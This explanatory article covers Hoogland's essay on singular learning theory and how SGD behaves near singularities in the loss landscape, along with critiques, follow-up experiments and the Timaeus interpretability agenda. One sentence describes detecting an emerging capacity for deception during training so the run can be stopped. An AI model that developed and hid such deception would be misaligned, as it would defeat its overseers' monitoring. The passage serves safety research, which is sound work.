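# Hoogland's "Spooky action at a distance in the loss landscape" and singular learning theory

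## What the essay argues, and the theory behind it

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it makes few errors on a set of training examples. A loss function measures the errors, and its values across all parameter settings form a surface called the loss landscape. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes small steps downhill on this surface, computing each one from a random batch of examples. In a large network, many parameter settings fit the training examples equally well, but some of them do badly on new data. Training still tends to end at settings that generalise, meaning they do well on new data too.

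Jesse Hoogland's essay "Spooky action at a distance in the loss landscape" is about one proposed explanation. Hoogland posted it on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, on 28 January 2023, according to *Singular Learning Theory*, the forum's list of posts on the subject. The list shows no author's name beside the title. It also shows none for jointly written posts, such as the later announcement of Timaeus, the research organisation Hoogland now directs, so the essay probably had a co-author, although it is written in the first person singular. Hoogland wrote it in the winter 2022 cohort of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Hoogland's mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

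The essay is a sequel to *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), a much longer introduction to the underlying theory that Hoogland posted ten days earlier. The essay makes little sense without some of that material.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different parameter settings can give the same function. The AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings, and shifts probability towards the settings that fit the data, rather than picking a single setting.

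The standard way to work with the resulting distribution is the Laplace approximation, which finds the best-fitting parameters and treats the distribution around them as a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. With enough data, this works well if the loss curves upward in every direction from the best point. It fails when the map from parameters to functions is not one-to-one. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights that lead into the unit and halving the weights that lead out leaves the network's function unchanged. A whole curve of settings therefore has the same loss, and no Gaussian fits a direction in which the loss stays constant. Parameters that can move in some direction with little or no change in loss are called degenerate.

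The ReLU symmetry holds at every setting of the weights, and Hoogland's introduction treats such symmetries as less interesting. Symmetries that hold only at particular settings matter more. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output.

Suppose a network has just two weights, a and b, and outputs a·b·x for input x, while the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to a²b², so it is lowest wherever a = 0 or b = 0. The minimum-loss set, the set of all parameter settings with the lowest loss, therefore consists of two lines that cross at the origin. The set has no well-defined tangent at the crossing, which makes that point a singularity. Cusps are also singularities.

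Watanabe's theory measures how degenerate such a point is by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which mathematicians also call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is the multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens.

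For example, take two losses with a single parameter x. For the loss x², a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴ allows x to range from −0.01 to 0.01, a length of 0.02. For the loss x⁴, the same tolerance allows −0.1 to 0.1, a length of 0.2. The lengths scale as ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/2 for x² and 1/4 for x⁴. Both losses have one minimum, at zero, but the allowed range around it is ten times as long for the flatter loss, x⁴. This ratio grows as the tolerance shrinks, reaching 100 at ε = 10⁻⁸.

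The multiplicity m matters when two values of λ are equal. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, a crossing with loss a²b² and a single straight valley with loss a² both have λ = 1/2. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the area where the loss is below ε is about 0.22 for the crossing and 0.04 for the valley. Two valleys that did not meet would total only 0.08. The crossing's extra area comes from the logarithm in the formula, because m is 2 at the crossing and 1 in the valley.

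Nobody can read λ off a realistic loss by eye. Watanabe's method is to "resolve" the singularity by finding new coordinates in which the loss near it becomes a product of powers. If the loss is already such a product in the ordinary coordinates, each factor x^(2k) contributes 1/(2k), and λ is the smallest contribution. (*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024) uses the same rule without the factor of 2, so its values are twice the standard ones.) After a change of coordinates, the calculation must also correct for how the change stretches volume.

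### Free energy

What turns this geometry into a statement about learning is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian model gives to the data. Lower is better. Watanabe showed that for n data points it grows as

n·L + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n,

plus terms that stay bounded, where L is the lowest loss the model can reach. The volume formula makes the last two terms plausible. In the Bayesian average, a setting whose loss is ε above the minimum carries a weight of about exp(−nε). This is close to one when ε is well below 1/n and close to zero when ε is well above it. The average therefore comes to roughly V(1/n), and the negative logarithm of V(1/n) is λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n, up to a constant.

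The Bayesian information criterion from classical statistics has the same form, but with (d/2)·log n in place of the λ and m terms, where d is the number of parameters. The two formulas agree when the loss curves upward in every direction, because λ is then d/2. In a singular model λ can be far smaller, and counting parameters then overstates the model's complexity. In the one-parameter example with n = 10,000, the classical complexity penalty is about 4.6, which is correct for x², but the correct penalty for x⁴ is about 2.3. The difference, also about 2.3, is the logarithm of the tenfold ratio between the lengths 0.2 and 0.02.

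The formula also connects λ to generalisation. The expected loss on the next data point equals the increase in free energy when n increases by one, which is L + λ/n to leading order. If two Bayesian models can reach the same lowest loss, the one with the smaller λ therefore has the smaller expected error on new data.

Hoogland applies the same formula to separate regions of one network's parameter space, each with its own L and λ. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. Up to about 43,000 data points, the simpler region has the lower free energy. Beyond that, the more accurate region does, and the Bayesian distribution shifts to it. SLT treats such a switch as a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

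Hoogland already worried in the introduction about how far the theory carries over to real training. Watanabe assumes, among other things, that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, which never happens in practice. The theory's "generalisation error" is not quite the quantity that engineers measure. Networks also learn by SGD rather than Bayesian updating, which Hoogland called the "overall biggest source of doubt". Replying to readers, Hoogland said that the influence of singularities is exact for Bayesian inference and conjectural for real networks, with some early experimental support.

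### From a random walk to Brownian motion

Even after writing the introduction, Hoogland found its main claim "weird and counterintuitive". The claim is that a few isolated points govern a model's expected behaviour over the whole landscape, even when the model is nowhere near them. The title borrows Einstein's phrase about quantum entanglement. The essay tries to give a physical intuition for the claim using random motion, which at least resembles SGD late in training.

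The essay starts with a simplifying assumption that training has gone on so long that the network moves only among points of minimum loss. Hoogland pictures a walker on a set of crossing curves who takes steps of fixed length and chooses at random among the places a step can reach. In the essay's drawing, the walker stands near a crossing, which is the singularity, and has seven places to go. Six lie towards the crossing or over it and one lies away from it, so the odds are 6:1 in favour of moving towards the singularity. The walker can still leave, but Hoogland claims that singularities are sticky enough for the "biggest" one to dominate the long-run distribution.

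On a graph, the claim can be checked by counting. Suppose two polygons share exactly one corner, and a walker moves at random between neighbouring corners. By a standard result of graph theory, the long-run share of time the walker spends at each corner is proportional to the number of edges that meet there. Four edges meet at the shared corner and two at every other, so with two ten-sided polygons the walker spends a tenth of the time at the shared corner and a twentieth at each of the other eighteen. If three polygons share the corner, the walker spends three times as long there as at any other corner. Hoogland compares this to the way well-connected people turn up among everyone's friends, and then proposes to recover the continuous curves of the first picture by letting the polygons grow without limit while the steps shrink to zero.

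A real network does not stay exactly on the minimum-loss set, so the next step lets the walker off the curves. Hoogland treats SGD late in training as a kind of Brownian motion, the jitter of a small particle in a fluid. Once the loss is low, the differences between one batch and the next no longer improve the network much. They push it about among settings that are equivalent as far as the training data go. The essay's test case is a particle in the energy landscape

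U = a·min((x₀−b)², (x₁−b)²),

in which x₀ and x₁ are the two coordinates, a determines how steep the valleys are and b where they lie. The landscape has two straight valleys with flat floors, one along x₀ = b and the other along x₁ = b, and they cross at a right angle. In the plots b is zero, so the crossing is at the origin. A particle that leaves one edge of the square comes back in at the opposite edge.

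Physics predicts that, after a long time, the particle's position will follow the Gibbs distribution, the equilibrium distribution of a noisy physical system. In this distribution, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). The energy is the same all along both valley floors, so the probability density should be the same there too, including at the crossing. Hoogland's simulation put noticeably more weight than predicted on the crossing and its surroundings, including points off the valley floors. The case for trapping near the minimum-loss set depends on this surprising result.

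The essay then quickly concludes that SGD works because it gets stuck near singularities, and singularities generalise further. The random walk and the simulation bear only on the claim that SGD gets stuck there, while the claim about generalisation comes from the introduction.

A reader asked Hoogland what the toy landscape represents. Two parameter settings can have equal training loss because they compute the same function, or because they compute different functions that fit the training data equally well. In the second case, the two settings may behave very differently on new data, but a drawing of the loss looks the same in both cases. Hoogland answered that the example was not based on a particular network and that the distinction made little difference in practice, since flat directions of either kind lower the effective number of parameters and can trap random motion.

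### Caveats and replies

Hoogland presented the mechanism tentatively, calling the intuition "hand-waving" in a footnote and warning readers not to take it too seriously as a model of SGD. In another footnote, Hoogland notes that the essay departs from SLT. In SLT, the landscape changes with every new data point, whereas the essay treats the landscape as fixed and new data as random kicks.

In the footnote about hand-waving, Hoogland also names the proper account, the density of states, and thanks "Dan" for it, presumably the mathematician Daniel Murfet, whose feedback the introduction also acknowledges. The density of states is the amount of parameter volume at each level of loss. In a comment on LessWrong, Leon Lang sketched how it enters the mathematics. The first step rewrites the Bayesian average over all parameters as an average over loss levels, with each level weighted by its volume.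 A further transform turns the density of states into a zeta function, and resolving the singularities makes that function computable. A commenter on Ege Erdil's *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023) explained the idea in plain words: as the band of loss above the minimum narrows, the volume in it clusters around the singular points. On this account, which involves no walker, the action at a distance is a fact about averages. Singular points dominate because most of the nearly optimal settings are near them, as with the x⁴ minimum and its hundredfold advantage over x².

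Hoogland later added a note crediting a post by the researcher Beren Millidge with a very similar hypothesis. Millidge's later *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) emphasises the noise in SGD. Some differences between parameter settings affect the loss so little that the randomness of the batches obscures them. SGD then behaves as if a region of such settings were flat, even if it is not, and Millidge calls this region a "pseudo-singularity". This would relax the essay's opening assumption, because training could behave as if it had reached a degenerate minimum well before it had.

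In the comments under the essay, one reader, who labelled the idea highly speculative, proposed picturing the low-loss region as a blob covered in tentacles. In this picture, gradient descent from a random start usually arrives in a tentacle. Random motion then carries the network into the blob, which holds most of the volume, and the network almost never returns to the tip of a tentacle. Volume alone would then explain generalisation, and any method that samples the region fairly would generalise as well as SGD. Hoogland was inclined to accept this as the more representative picture once one counts broad basins, where the loss rises only slightly, and cited supporting work by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and their colleagues. Hoogland thought singularities inside the blob might still have an outsized effect on the points around them.

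Another comment suggested simulating SGD with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the speed of the last, because networks are trained that way in practice and the simulation would be no harder. The commenter expected a weaker version of the same effect, because sampling methods with momentum explore a distribution more thoroughly. Hoogland posted a follow-up on 6 February.

The same commenter also objected to Hoogland's original wording of the conclusion, that singularities turn random motion into a useful search for generalisation. That holds only if points nearer a singularity generalise better, which the essay does not show. The commenter proposed splitting the claim in two: SGD lands close to singularities more often than the shape of the potential accounts for, and the settings there do better on new data. Hoogland agreed that the original wording was deliberately provocative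 and went too far, and the essay's closing line now makes the two claims separately. Hoogland had been more careful on this point when replying to a reader under the earlier introduction, saying that the theory does not necessarily imply that crossings generalise, only that they have a disproportionate effect on how well models in that landscape tend to generalise.

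## Do singularities trap a network in training?

### Crossings on paper

Hoogland's polygon example stops working as the polygons gain corners. With two ten-sided polygons, the walker spends 10% of its time at the shared corner and 5% at each other corner, but with a thousand corners each, the shares are 0.1% and 0.05%. The ratio stays at two while the crossing's share goes to zero. Adding polygons doesn't raise that share, because when k polygons with N corners each meet at one corner, the walker spends 1/N of its time there for any k, and 1/(kN) at each other corner. In the continuous limit that Hoogland wanted to reach, the time a walker spends on a stretch of curve is therefore proportional to the stretch's length, so it spends none at a crossing, which has no length. The 6:1 odds in the essay's drawing disappear in the same limit, because on straight lines the odds are uneven only when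 the crossing is less than a step away.

Away from the curves, the important quantity is the share of the nearly optimal area that lies near the crossing. The essay's potential has valleys along the axes and equals min(x², y²) up to a constant. If the parameters x and y run from −1 to 1, the points with a loss below ε form a cross whose arms have a constant width of 2√ε. The central square, where both parameters are within 0.1 of zero, contains a tenth of the valleys' length and so about a tenth of the cross's area, however small ε is.

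The smooth loss x²y² has the same minimum-loss set, but its valleys widen towards the crossing. With s = √ε, the centre's share of the nearly optimal area is

(1 + ln(0.01/s)) / (1 + ln(1/s)),

which tends to one as s shrinks. A third line through the origin makes the effect much stronger:

| Loss | Centre's share at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Centre's share at ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | λ at the crossing | λ along the valleys |
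|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x², y²) | 10% | 10% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x²y² | 55% | 76% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x²y²(x+y)² | 67% | 99% | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For x²y², the crossing's only advantage is its higher multiplicity m, so its share grows logarithmically as ε shrinks. The share does not reach 90% until ε is about 10⁻³⁹, which corresponds to about 10³⁹ data points.

The value 1/3 comes from a change of coordinates. David Kewei Lin quotes a form of the rule for λ that accounts for stretched volume, in which a coordinate with power κ in the loss and power τ in the volume element contributes (τ+1)/κ. Setting y = tx turns the three-line loss into x⁶t²(1+t)² and the area element into |x| dx dt. The coordinate x contributes (1+1)/6 = 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 from t, so λ is 1/3. The centre's area shrinks as ε^(1/3) and the rest as ε^(1/2), so the ratio of the centre's area to the rest grows as a power of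 1/ε.

So the theory's claim about singular points is right for both smooth losses, but the potential Hoogland chose to illustrate it does not have the property. This makes the essay's simulation hard to interpret. As Erdil notes in *My impression of singular learning theory*, Langevin dynamics, the standard model of Brownian motion in a potential, converges to the Gibbs distribution. In the landscape x²y², that distribution is concentrated around the crossing because the valleys are wider there. In the essay's landscape it is not, so the excess Hoogland observed must have another cause. The simulation's finite steps could produce an excess, and so could a run that started near the crossing and was too short for the starting positions to stop mattering. The essay links to its code, but its text gives no step size, run length or starting point. A short run from uniformly random starting points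 would instead produce a deficit, because particles that slide straight to the nearest valley end in the centre only if they began there, which is true of 1% of them.

Hoogland partly conceded the point in the follow-up of 6 February, noting that statisticians consider this kind of trapping a problem because samplers that get stuck in corners give biased estimates. But Hoogland argued that the bias might be useful in deep learning.

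The alignment researcher Joar Skalse raised a similar objection with the loss min(|x|, |y|). Skalse argued that a random walk on this loss visits the neighbourhood of (0, 0) more often than that of any other single low-loss point, but spends most of its time elsewhere. The area calculation supports this, since the low-loss region is the same cross with arms of constant width. Watanabe's theorems do not cover this example because they assume an analytic loss, one that equals its own power series near every point. Any analytic approximation to min(|x|, |y|) is flatter around the origin, and Skalse accepts that this flatness creates a basin that is easy to get stuck in. Networks built from ReLU units have kinks and are not analytic, but kinks alone do not remove the effect. For one ReLU unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, whose correct output is always zero, the loss averaged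 over inputs spread evenly around zero is still proportional to a²b², because the two weights multiply.

A more serious problem is the amount of data needed. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* examines a two-layer network with 256 weights that has to output zero for every input, and whose singularity has λ = 64. The post breaks the network's output into a series of components, each much smaller than the last. A dataset of n points can reveal only the components that contribute more than about 1/n to the loss, so at realistic n the network has far fewer effective degrees of freedom than its singularity implies. In a sampling experiment, the measured complexity rose roughly as the square of log n. The post estimates that measuring the true value of 64 would take more data than the visible universe could hold. The flatness that matters in practice would then be flatness within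 a finite tolerance, which need not come from a singularity.

### Hoogland's follow-up experiments

Even if most of the nearly optimal volume lies near singular points, SGD might not sample that volume evenly. One commenter on Erdil's post could see why SGD would favour broad basins, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the points where several basins intersect, which is the part specific to SLT. Others debated whether reaching such a point would matter, since every point on the two lines in the a·b·x network gives the same function, including the origin, where they cross. The reply was that training stops near the minimum-loss set, not exactly on it. If both weights are off by 0.01, the output is about 0.01x near (0, 1) but only 0.0001x near the origin.

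Hoogland's follow-up tested SGD on the essay's landscape. Each run began at a uniformly random point and took 100 steps down the gradient, with a little Gaussian noise added after each step. The crossing was repulsive, and the final positions avoided it. This happens because the gradient points straight at the nearer valley, and once a run is on the valley floor, only the noise moves it along the floor.

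Hoogland then added a regularisation term, an extra penalty on the parameters, that pulled them towards the point (−1, −1). The crossing became attractive again, even though it no longer had the lowest total loss. Stronger noise had the same effect, and momentum made little difference. The effect of regularisation may arise partly because it pulls runs on two of the four arms through the crossing towards lower total loss, so a count after 100 steps would include some runs that were only passing through.

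The result suggested to Hoogland that regularisation might have a hidden function, which is to let the network drift along the valley floor until it happens to reach a setting that generalises better. Without regularisation, SGD reaches the floor and more or less stays where it lands. If this drift were the main benefit, other kinds of drift should work too.

Hoogland tried this on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and begins to generalise suddenly, much later. The task was modular addition, a standard one for the purpose, on which networks usually grok only with weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps shrinking the weights. Hoogland took networks with low training error and high test error, removed the weight decay and tried to make them drift in several ways:

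- a reward for moving away from the point that ordinary training had reached
- a penalty that favoured large weights, the opposite of weight decay
- extra noise after every step
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the loss as potential energy and simulates a particle moving through it

None of them produced grokking. The best sustained gain in test accuracy was about 5% over Adam (a common variant of SGD) without weight decay. The reward for moving away and the extra noise each gave a small gain that then levelled off. Favouring large weights raised accuracy by up to 40%, but the gain was unstable and the network finished worse than it had started. These three methods worked only with little or no momentum, and worked best when test accuracy was already near 50%.

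Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most direct test, because it comes closest to the Brownian motion described in the essay, but it failed at every setting. It failed even with regularisation, where at low temperature it should have behaved like slow gradient descent. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Hoogland blamed it on the difficulty of sampling in many dimensions and a small computing budget.

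Hoogland concluded that the strong form of the idea, that regularisation helps only by making the minimum-loss set easier to explore, is probably wrong, and that small weights themselves help generalisation. The temporary gain from large weights left a weaker form possible. Hoogland noted that even a positive result would not have settled the role of singularities, because simple functions may just take up more volume. One commenter added that networks sometimes grok without explicit regularisation, and that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, can also cause grokking, which gives some reason to think noise can help.

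### Noise that fades at flat points

The essay's particle receives the same jitter everywhere, but the noise in SGD varies with the parameters, as *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows with very small models. Each model multiplies its input by Q, a polynomial in one or two parameters, and the targets are random noise around zero, so the expected loss is Q² plus a constant.

The first experiment has one parameter w and the loss (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴, with a sharp minimum on the left and a flatter one on the right. Of 10,000 runs that began at random points between the two, almost all were in the flatter minimum within 500 steps, and the number left in the sharp one fell exponentially. This looks like the Bayesian prediction, but it depended on the sharpness of the left-hand minimum and on the learning rate (the size of each step), which had to exceed about 0.007. Moving the minima further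 apart raised the barrier between them but made escape easier, because it also made the left-hand minimum sharper. When the exponents were changed to 4 and 6, so that both minima were flat, no run crossed to the flatter one.

The two-parameter experiments are closer to Hoogland's picture because their minimum-loss points form a line, x = 0, with a more degenerate point at the origin. For the loss (x² + y²)²x², SGD moved along the line towards the origin, slowing markedly as it approached. For (x² + y²)²x⁴, it reached the line and stopped. After 5,000 steps the 1,000 runs were still spread along the line, while the Bayesian distribution increasingly concentrated on the origin as data accumulated.

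The two losses behave differently because each training example's gradient contains the slope of Q as a factor. In the first loss, Q still has a slope across the line, so random batches keep pushing the parameters off it. Off the line, the loss slopes towards the origin, so the parameters zigzag into it. In the second loss, the slope of Q is zero everywhere on the line, so every batch gives a zero gradient and the parameters don't move. More generally, in these models the variance of the noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature of the loss, so the noise disappears in exactly the directions where the loss is flat.

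In this account, a network gets stuck at whichever degenerate point it reaches, which need not be the most degenerate one. The second comparison is a little less damaging to SLT than it looks, because in standard units λ is 1/4 both at the origin and along the line. Only m differs, so the Bayesian posterior favors the origin by just a logarithmic factor. In the first loss, where SGD did reach the origin, λ falls from 1/2 on the line to 1/3 at the origin.

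### Noise that attracts

Fading noise can also pull a network into a singularity. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies invariant sets, regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it has entered. A setting that fits every training example perfectly is an invariant set, because every batch gradient there is zero. Hoogland's random walk along the minimum-loss set would then never start, unless something such as noisy labels kept the gradients nonzero. Other invariant sets come from the network's symmetries. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, they stay zero, and if two units in a layer have identical weights, they stay identical. In both cases, the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

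Close to such a set, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, and noise of this kind tends to shrink things. A quantity that alternately grows by half and falls by half loses a quarter of its value every two steps, although its average percentage change is zero. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues find that the set attracts SGD if

L″ + ½D″ > 0

and repels it if the sum is negative. Here L″ is the curvature of the loss at the set, and D″ measures how fast the noise grows with distance. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Since L″ can be negative, a large enough learning rate can hold a network at a saddle point or even at the top of a hill, where the loss is not minimal in any sense.

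Their smallest example is a single unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, trained with random noise on the labels. The point where both weights are zero attracts SGD when the noise is strong enough compared with the signal, meaning the correlation between inputs and correct outputs. In simulations, the collapse began abruptly at the predicted noise level. With a linear unit, this is the a·b·x network, and the attracting point is its crossing. The correct output in that network is always zero, so there is no signal and any amount of label noise is enough. This is the mechanism that the commenter on Erdil's post could not see, at least for this landscape. It depends on how the noise varies from place to place, which the essay's Brownian motion leaves out, and λ does not appear in the condition.

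The effect also appears in image classifiers of practical size. Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, and counted two units as identical if their weights differed by less than 10%. After training, several layers contained large clusters of near-identical units. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units, but batch size had no simple effect, even though the formula also includes it.

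To link collapse with generalisation, they trained with a learning rate of 0.1 long after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, then dropped it to 0.01 at different times. Networks that had spent longer at the high rate reached higher test accuracy after the drop and had fewer independent units. This fits the idea that noise simplifies the network while the loss curve looks flat, but it is still a correlation between two effects of a longer run. Random batches are also not necessary for good generalisation. Geiping and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, matched SGD by training on the whole dataset at every step and adding an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient.

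### How far a trained network drifts

Ordinary Brownian motion covers a distance proportional to the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model SGD late in training as something slower, like a fluid seeping through porous rock. The pores are the regions of low loss, and λ measures how much room they offer. In the model, the distance a network's weights have moved after t steps grows as t^α, with

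α = d/(2λ),

where d, the spectral dimension, describes how fast SGD spreads through the space it can actually reach. Large volumes of low loss slow the spread down, which is close to Hoogland's stickiness.

They measured the exponent α in six networks. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.49 in three small language models and was 0.004 or less in three image classifiers, compared with 0.5 for Brownian motion. Over a hundred times as many training steps, Brownian motion would carry the weights ten times as far, an exponent of 0.33 about 4.6 times as far, and an exponent of 0.004 only about 2% farther. The classifiers had almost stopped moving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network wanders along the bottom of the landscape until it reaches a better setting.

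The fits explain at least 98% of the variance, which confirms that distance follows a power law. They don't test the role of λ, because d comes from fitting the same equation to the same movements. The theory's prediction that d never exceeds λ doesn't test it either, since it is equivalent to saying that α is at most 0.5. Better evidence comes from fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, where the average λ correlated strongly with the total distance moved, regardless of the diffusion model.

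Hennick and De Baerdemacker also compared the solutions SGD reaches with those Bayesian learning would favour. They trained many identical networks on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters and approximated the Bayesian distribution by sampling. SGD tended to settle in areas of low λ, and it favoured one cluster more than the Bayesian distribution did. After a correction for how accessible each region is to SGD, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) of 0.009. Some of this agreement comes from fitting, because they chose a length scale in the correction by comparing the theory with the observed SGD results.

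In the version published in 2026, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the result to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists". The theory does not cover Adam and similar methods, whose spectral dimension can change during training. A network that has almost stopped moving also may not have reached a minimum. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, by Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, describes long channels in which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while two units' incoming weights become equal and their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. A network in such a channel can look as if it has settled at a flat minimum, even though the channel has none.

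## From the essay to a research programme

After the posts, Hoogland and others began measuring the geometry of the loss landscape in trained networks. They kept the claim that this geometry reflects what a network has learned, but their research did not depend on the random walk.

### From the January posts to Timaeus

Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had been studying Watanabe's theory for several years when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask what it could offer AI alignment. Murfet told AXRP that the first email went unanswered and that the initial reply was negative, because the theory seemed too far from what alignment researchers needed. Murfet changed this view after reading more about the alignment problem and becoming convinced that AI would keep improving.

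*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* thanks both for feedback, so Hoogland was in contact with them by January 2023. On 1 April, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023) announced a two-week summit on SLT and alignment, with all three among the speakers. The summit began on 19 June with a week of introductory lectures, which the Topos Institute live-streamed, according to Shaowei Lin's *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (2023). The second week, in Berkeley, was for research talks.

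The essay seems to have played little part in this. Its companion was better known, with 179 points from LessWrong voters to the essay's 61. Liam Carroll's *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), part of a series of posts written to prepare people for the summit, recommended Hoogland's "introduction to SLT" as preliminary reading. The research agenda came out on 12 July, and Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, trace it to a meeting of the SLT and alignment communities. Murfet recalls that he had the first ideas for it around the middle of 2023 and that Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several students then developed them. In an interview with Filan (2024), *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland also gives Murfet the main credit.

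*Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, October 2023) introduced an organisation to carry out the agenda. The organisation started with a $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund. Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's mentor at the time of the essay, was one of the main funders and also became an adviser.

### The agenda and how it could fail

Mechanistic interpretability usually studies what the parts of a trained network compute. Developmental interpretability, as Hoogland and colleagues define it, studies how those parts form during training, much as a developmental biologist studies an embryo to understand an adult animal. The working hypothesis is that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions that researchers can organise their study of the whole network around them. If so, researchers could look for sudden changes in the geometry around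 the network's current parameters, find the weights involved and work out what had formed. Ideally, they could stop a training run when something dangerous, such as a capacity for deception, began to appear.

One of the agenda's two motivating examples is the induction circuit that Olsson and colleagues studied in language models. When a word appears again in a text, this circuit looks up what followed it the first time and predicts the same thing. The other is Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition, in which small networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

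The theory does not directly cover either example, because SLT's phase transitions are shifts of a probability distribution, while a training run follows a single point in parameter space. Hoogland and colleagues admitted that physics has no phase transitions for an individual particle. They still conjectured that most of the sudden changes people see in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense, because the same landscape shapes both the distribution and the training run.

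In the comments on *Announcing Timaeus*, a reader objected that an S-shaped loss curve does not establish a phase transition, since several components improving together can produce the same curve. A member of the team replied with a proposed test. Suppose training moves a network from one region of parameter space to another with a lower loss. If the new region also has a higher learning coefficient, as in the example of the regions with λ = 10 and λ = 50, the Bayesian distribution will make the same move once the sample size is large enough. If the new region has a lower coefficient, the Bayesian distribution concentrates there from the start and no transition occurs. The team had confirmed such a transition in the toy model of superposition, but considered the matter unsettled for larger networks.

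Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the agenda could fail:

- Transitions could be too infrequent, with a few large structures forming suddenly and almost everything else gradually.
- They could be too frequent, happening somewhere in the network almost all the time, with no good way to pick out the important ones.
- They could be too large, involving most of the network at once, so that each one is as hard to interpret as the finished network.
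- They could be too isolated, producing structures that nobody can fit together into an account of the whole.

They had some evidence against the third. Li and colleagues, for example, had found that networks can perform very well even when trained only within a space of very few dimensions. They planned to spend six months checking the rest on known examples, and expected to know by then whether the approach "has legs".

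### Estimating the local learning coefficient

All of this requires a number that researchers can measure in a real network. Resolving singularities by hand is hopeless at that scale, so they estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), the learning coefficient of the neighbourhood of one trained setting w*. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the standard estimator:

λ̂ = nβ·(mean loss of the samples − loss at w*).

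Here n is the number of data points, and the samples are parameter settings near w*. A sampler draws them with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss on the data. The second term acts like a spring that keeps the samples near w*, and γ is its stiffness. The first term favours low loss, and β is an inverse temperature. The usual choice is β = 1/log n, the value at which Watanabe showed that the average loss gives the free energy to leading order.

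For n = 10⁶, log n is about 13.8, so nβ is about 72,400. If the samples' average loss is 0.0005 higher than the trained network's loss, λ̂ is about 36. A model with 72 parameters and no flat directions would have the same value.

The formula follows from the volume law that defines λ. If the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum grows as ε^λ, the volume per unit of loss at ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler weights this by exp(−nβε), which makes the average loss above the minimum λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For the losses x² and x⁴, the results are 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values. At this temperature, the samples on x⁴ spread more than ten times as far from the minimum as those on x², but their average loss is half as high.

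The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on random batches and adds Gaussian noise to each step. It moves much like the jittering particle in Hoogland's essay, but here the noise is used to probe the landscape around a network that has already been trained. Because SGLD only has to explore one neighbourhood, it avoids part of the problem that made Hoogland's grokking experiments fail.

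Murfet was at first "extremely pessimistic" that anyone could estimate the coefficient in large networks, because nobody can sample accurately from their Bayesian distributions. Estimation turned out to need less accuracy than Murfet had feared. Murfet told AXRP that Zach Furman and Edmund Lau tested SGLD on deep linear networks (which only multiply matrices) with up to 100 million parameters. The estimates were fairly accurate when compared with the true coefficients, which Miki Aoyagi had derived. But deep linear networks are less degenerate than ordinary ones, and there is no comparable check for language models. Murfet thought the absolute values of the estimates for language models were probably wrong, and trusted changes in those values more.

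The estimator also measures the landscape at a single height, about 0.0005 in the worked case, rather than in the limit that defines λ. The value at that height and the value in the limit can be far apart, as with the network that learned to output zero.

### Stages and attention heads

The first large test was on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. Murfet and five co-authors, including Hoogland, studied it in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), later published under a title about loss landscape degeneracy. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with about three million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided the run into four or five stages, in which the networks learned different kinds of things.

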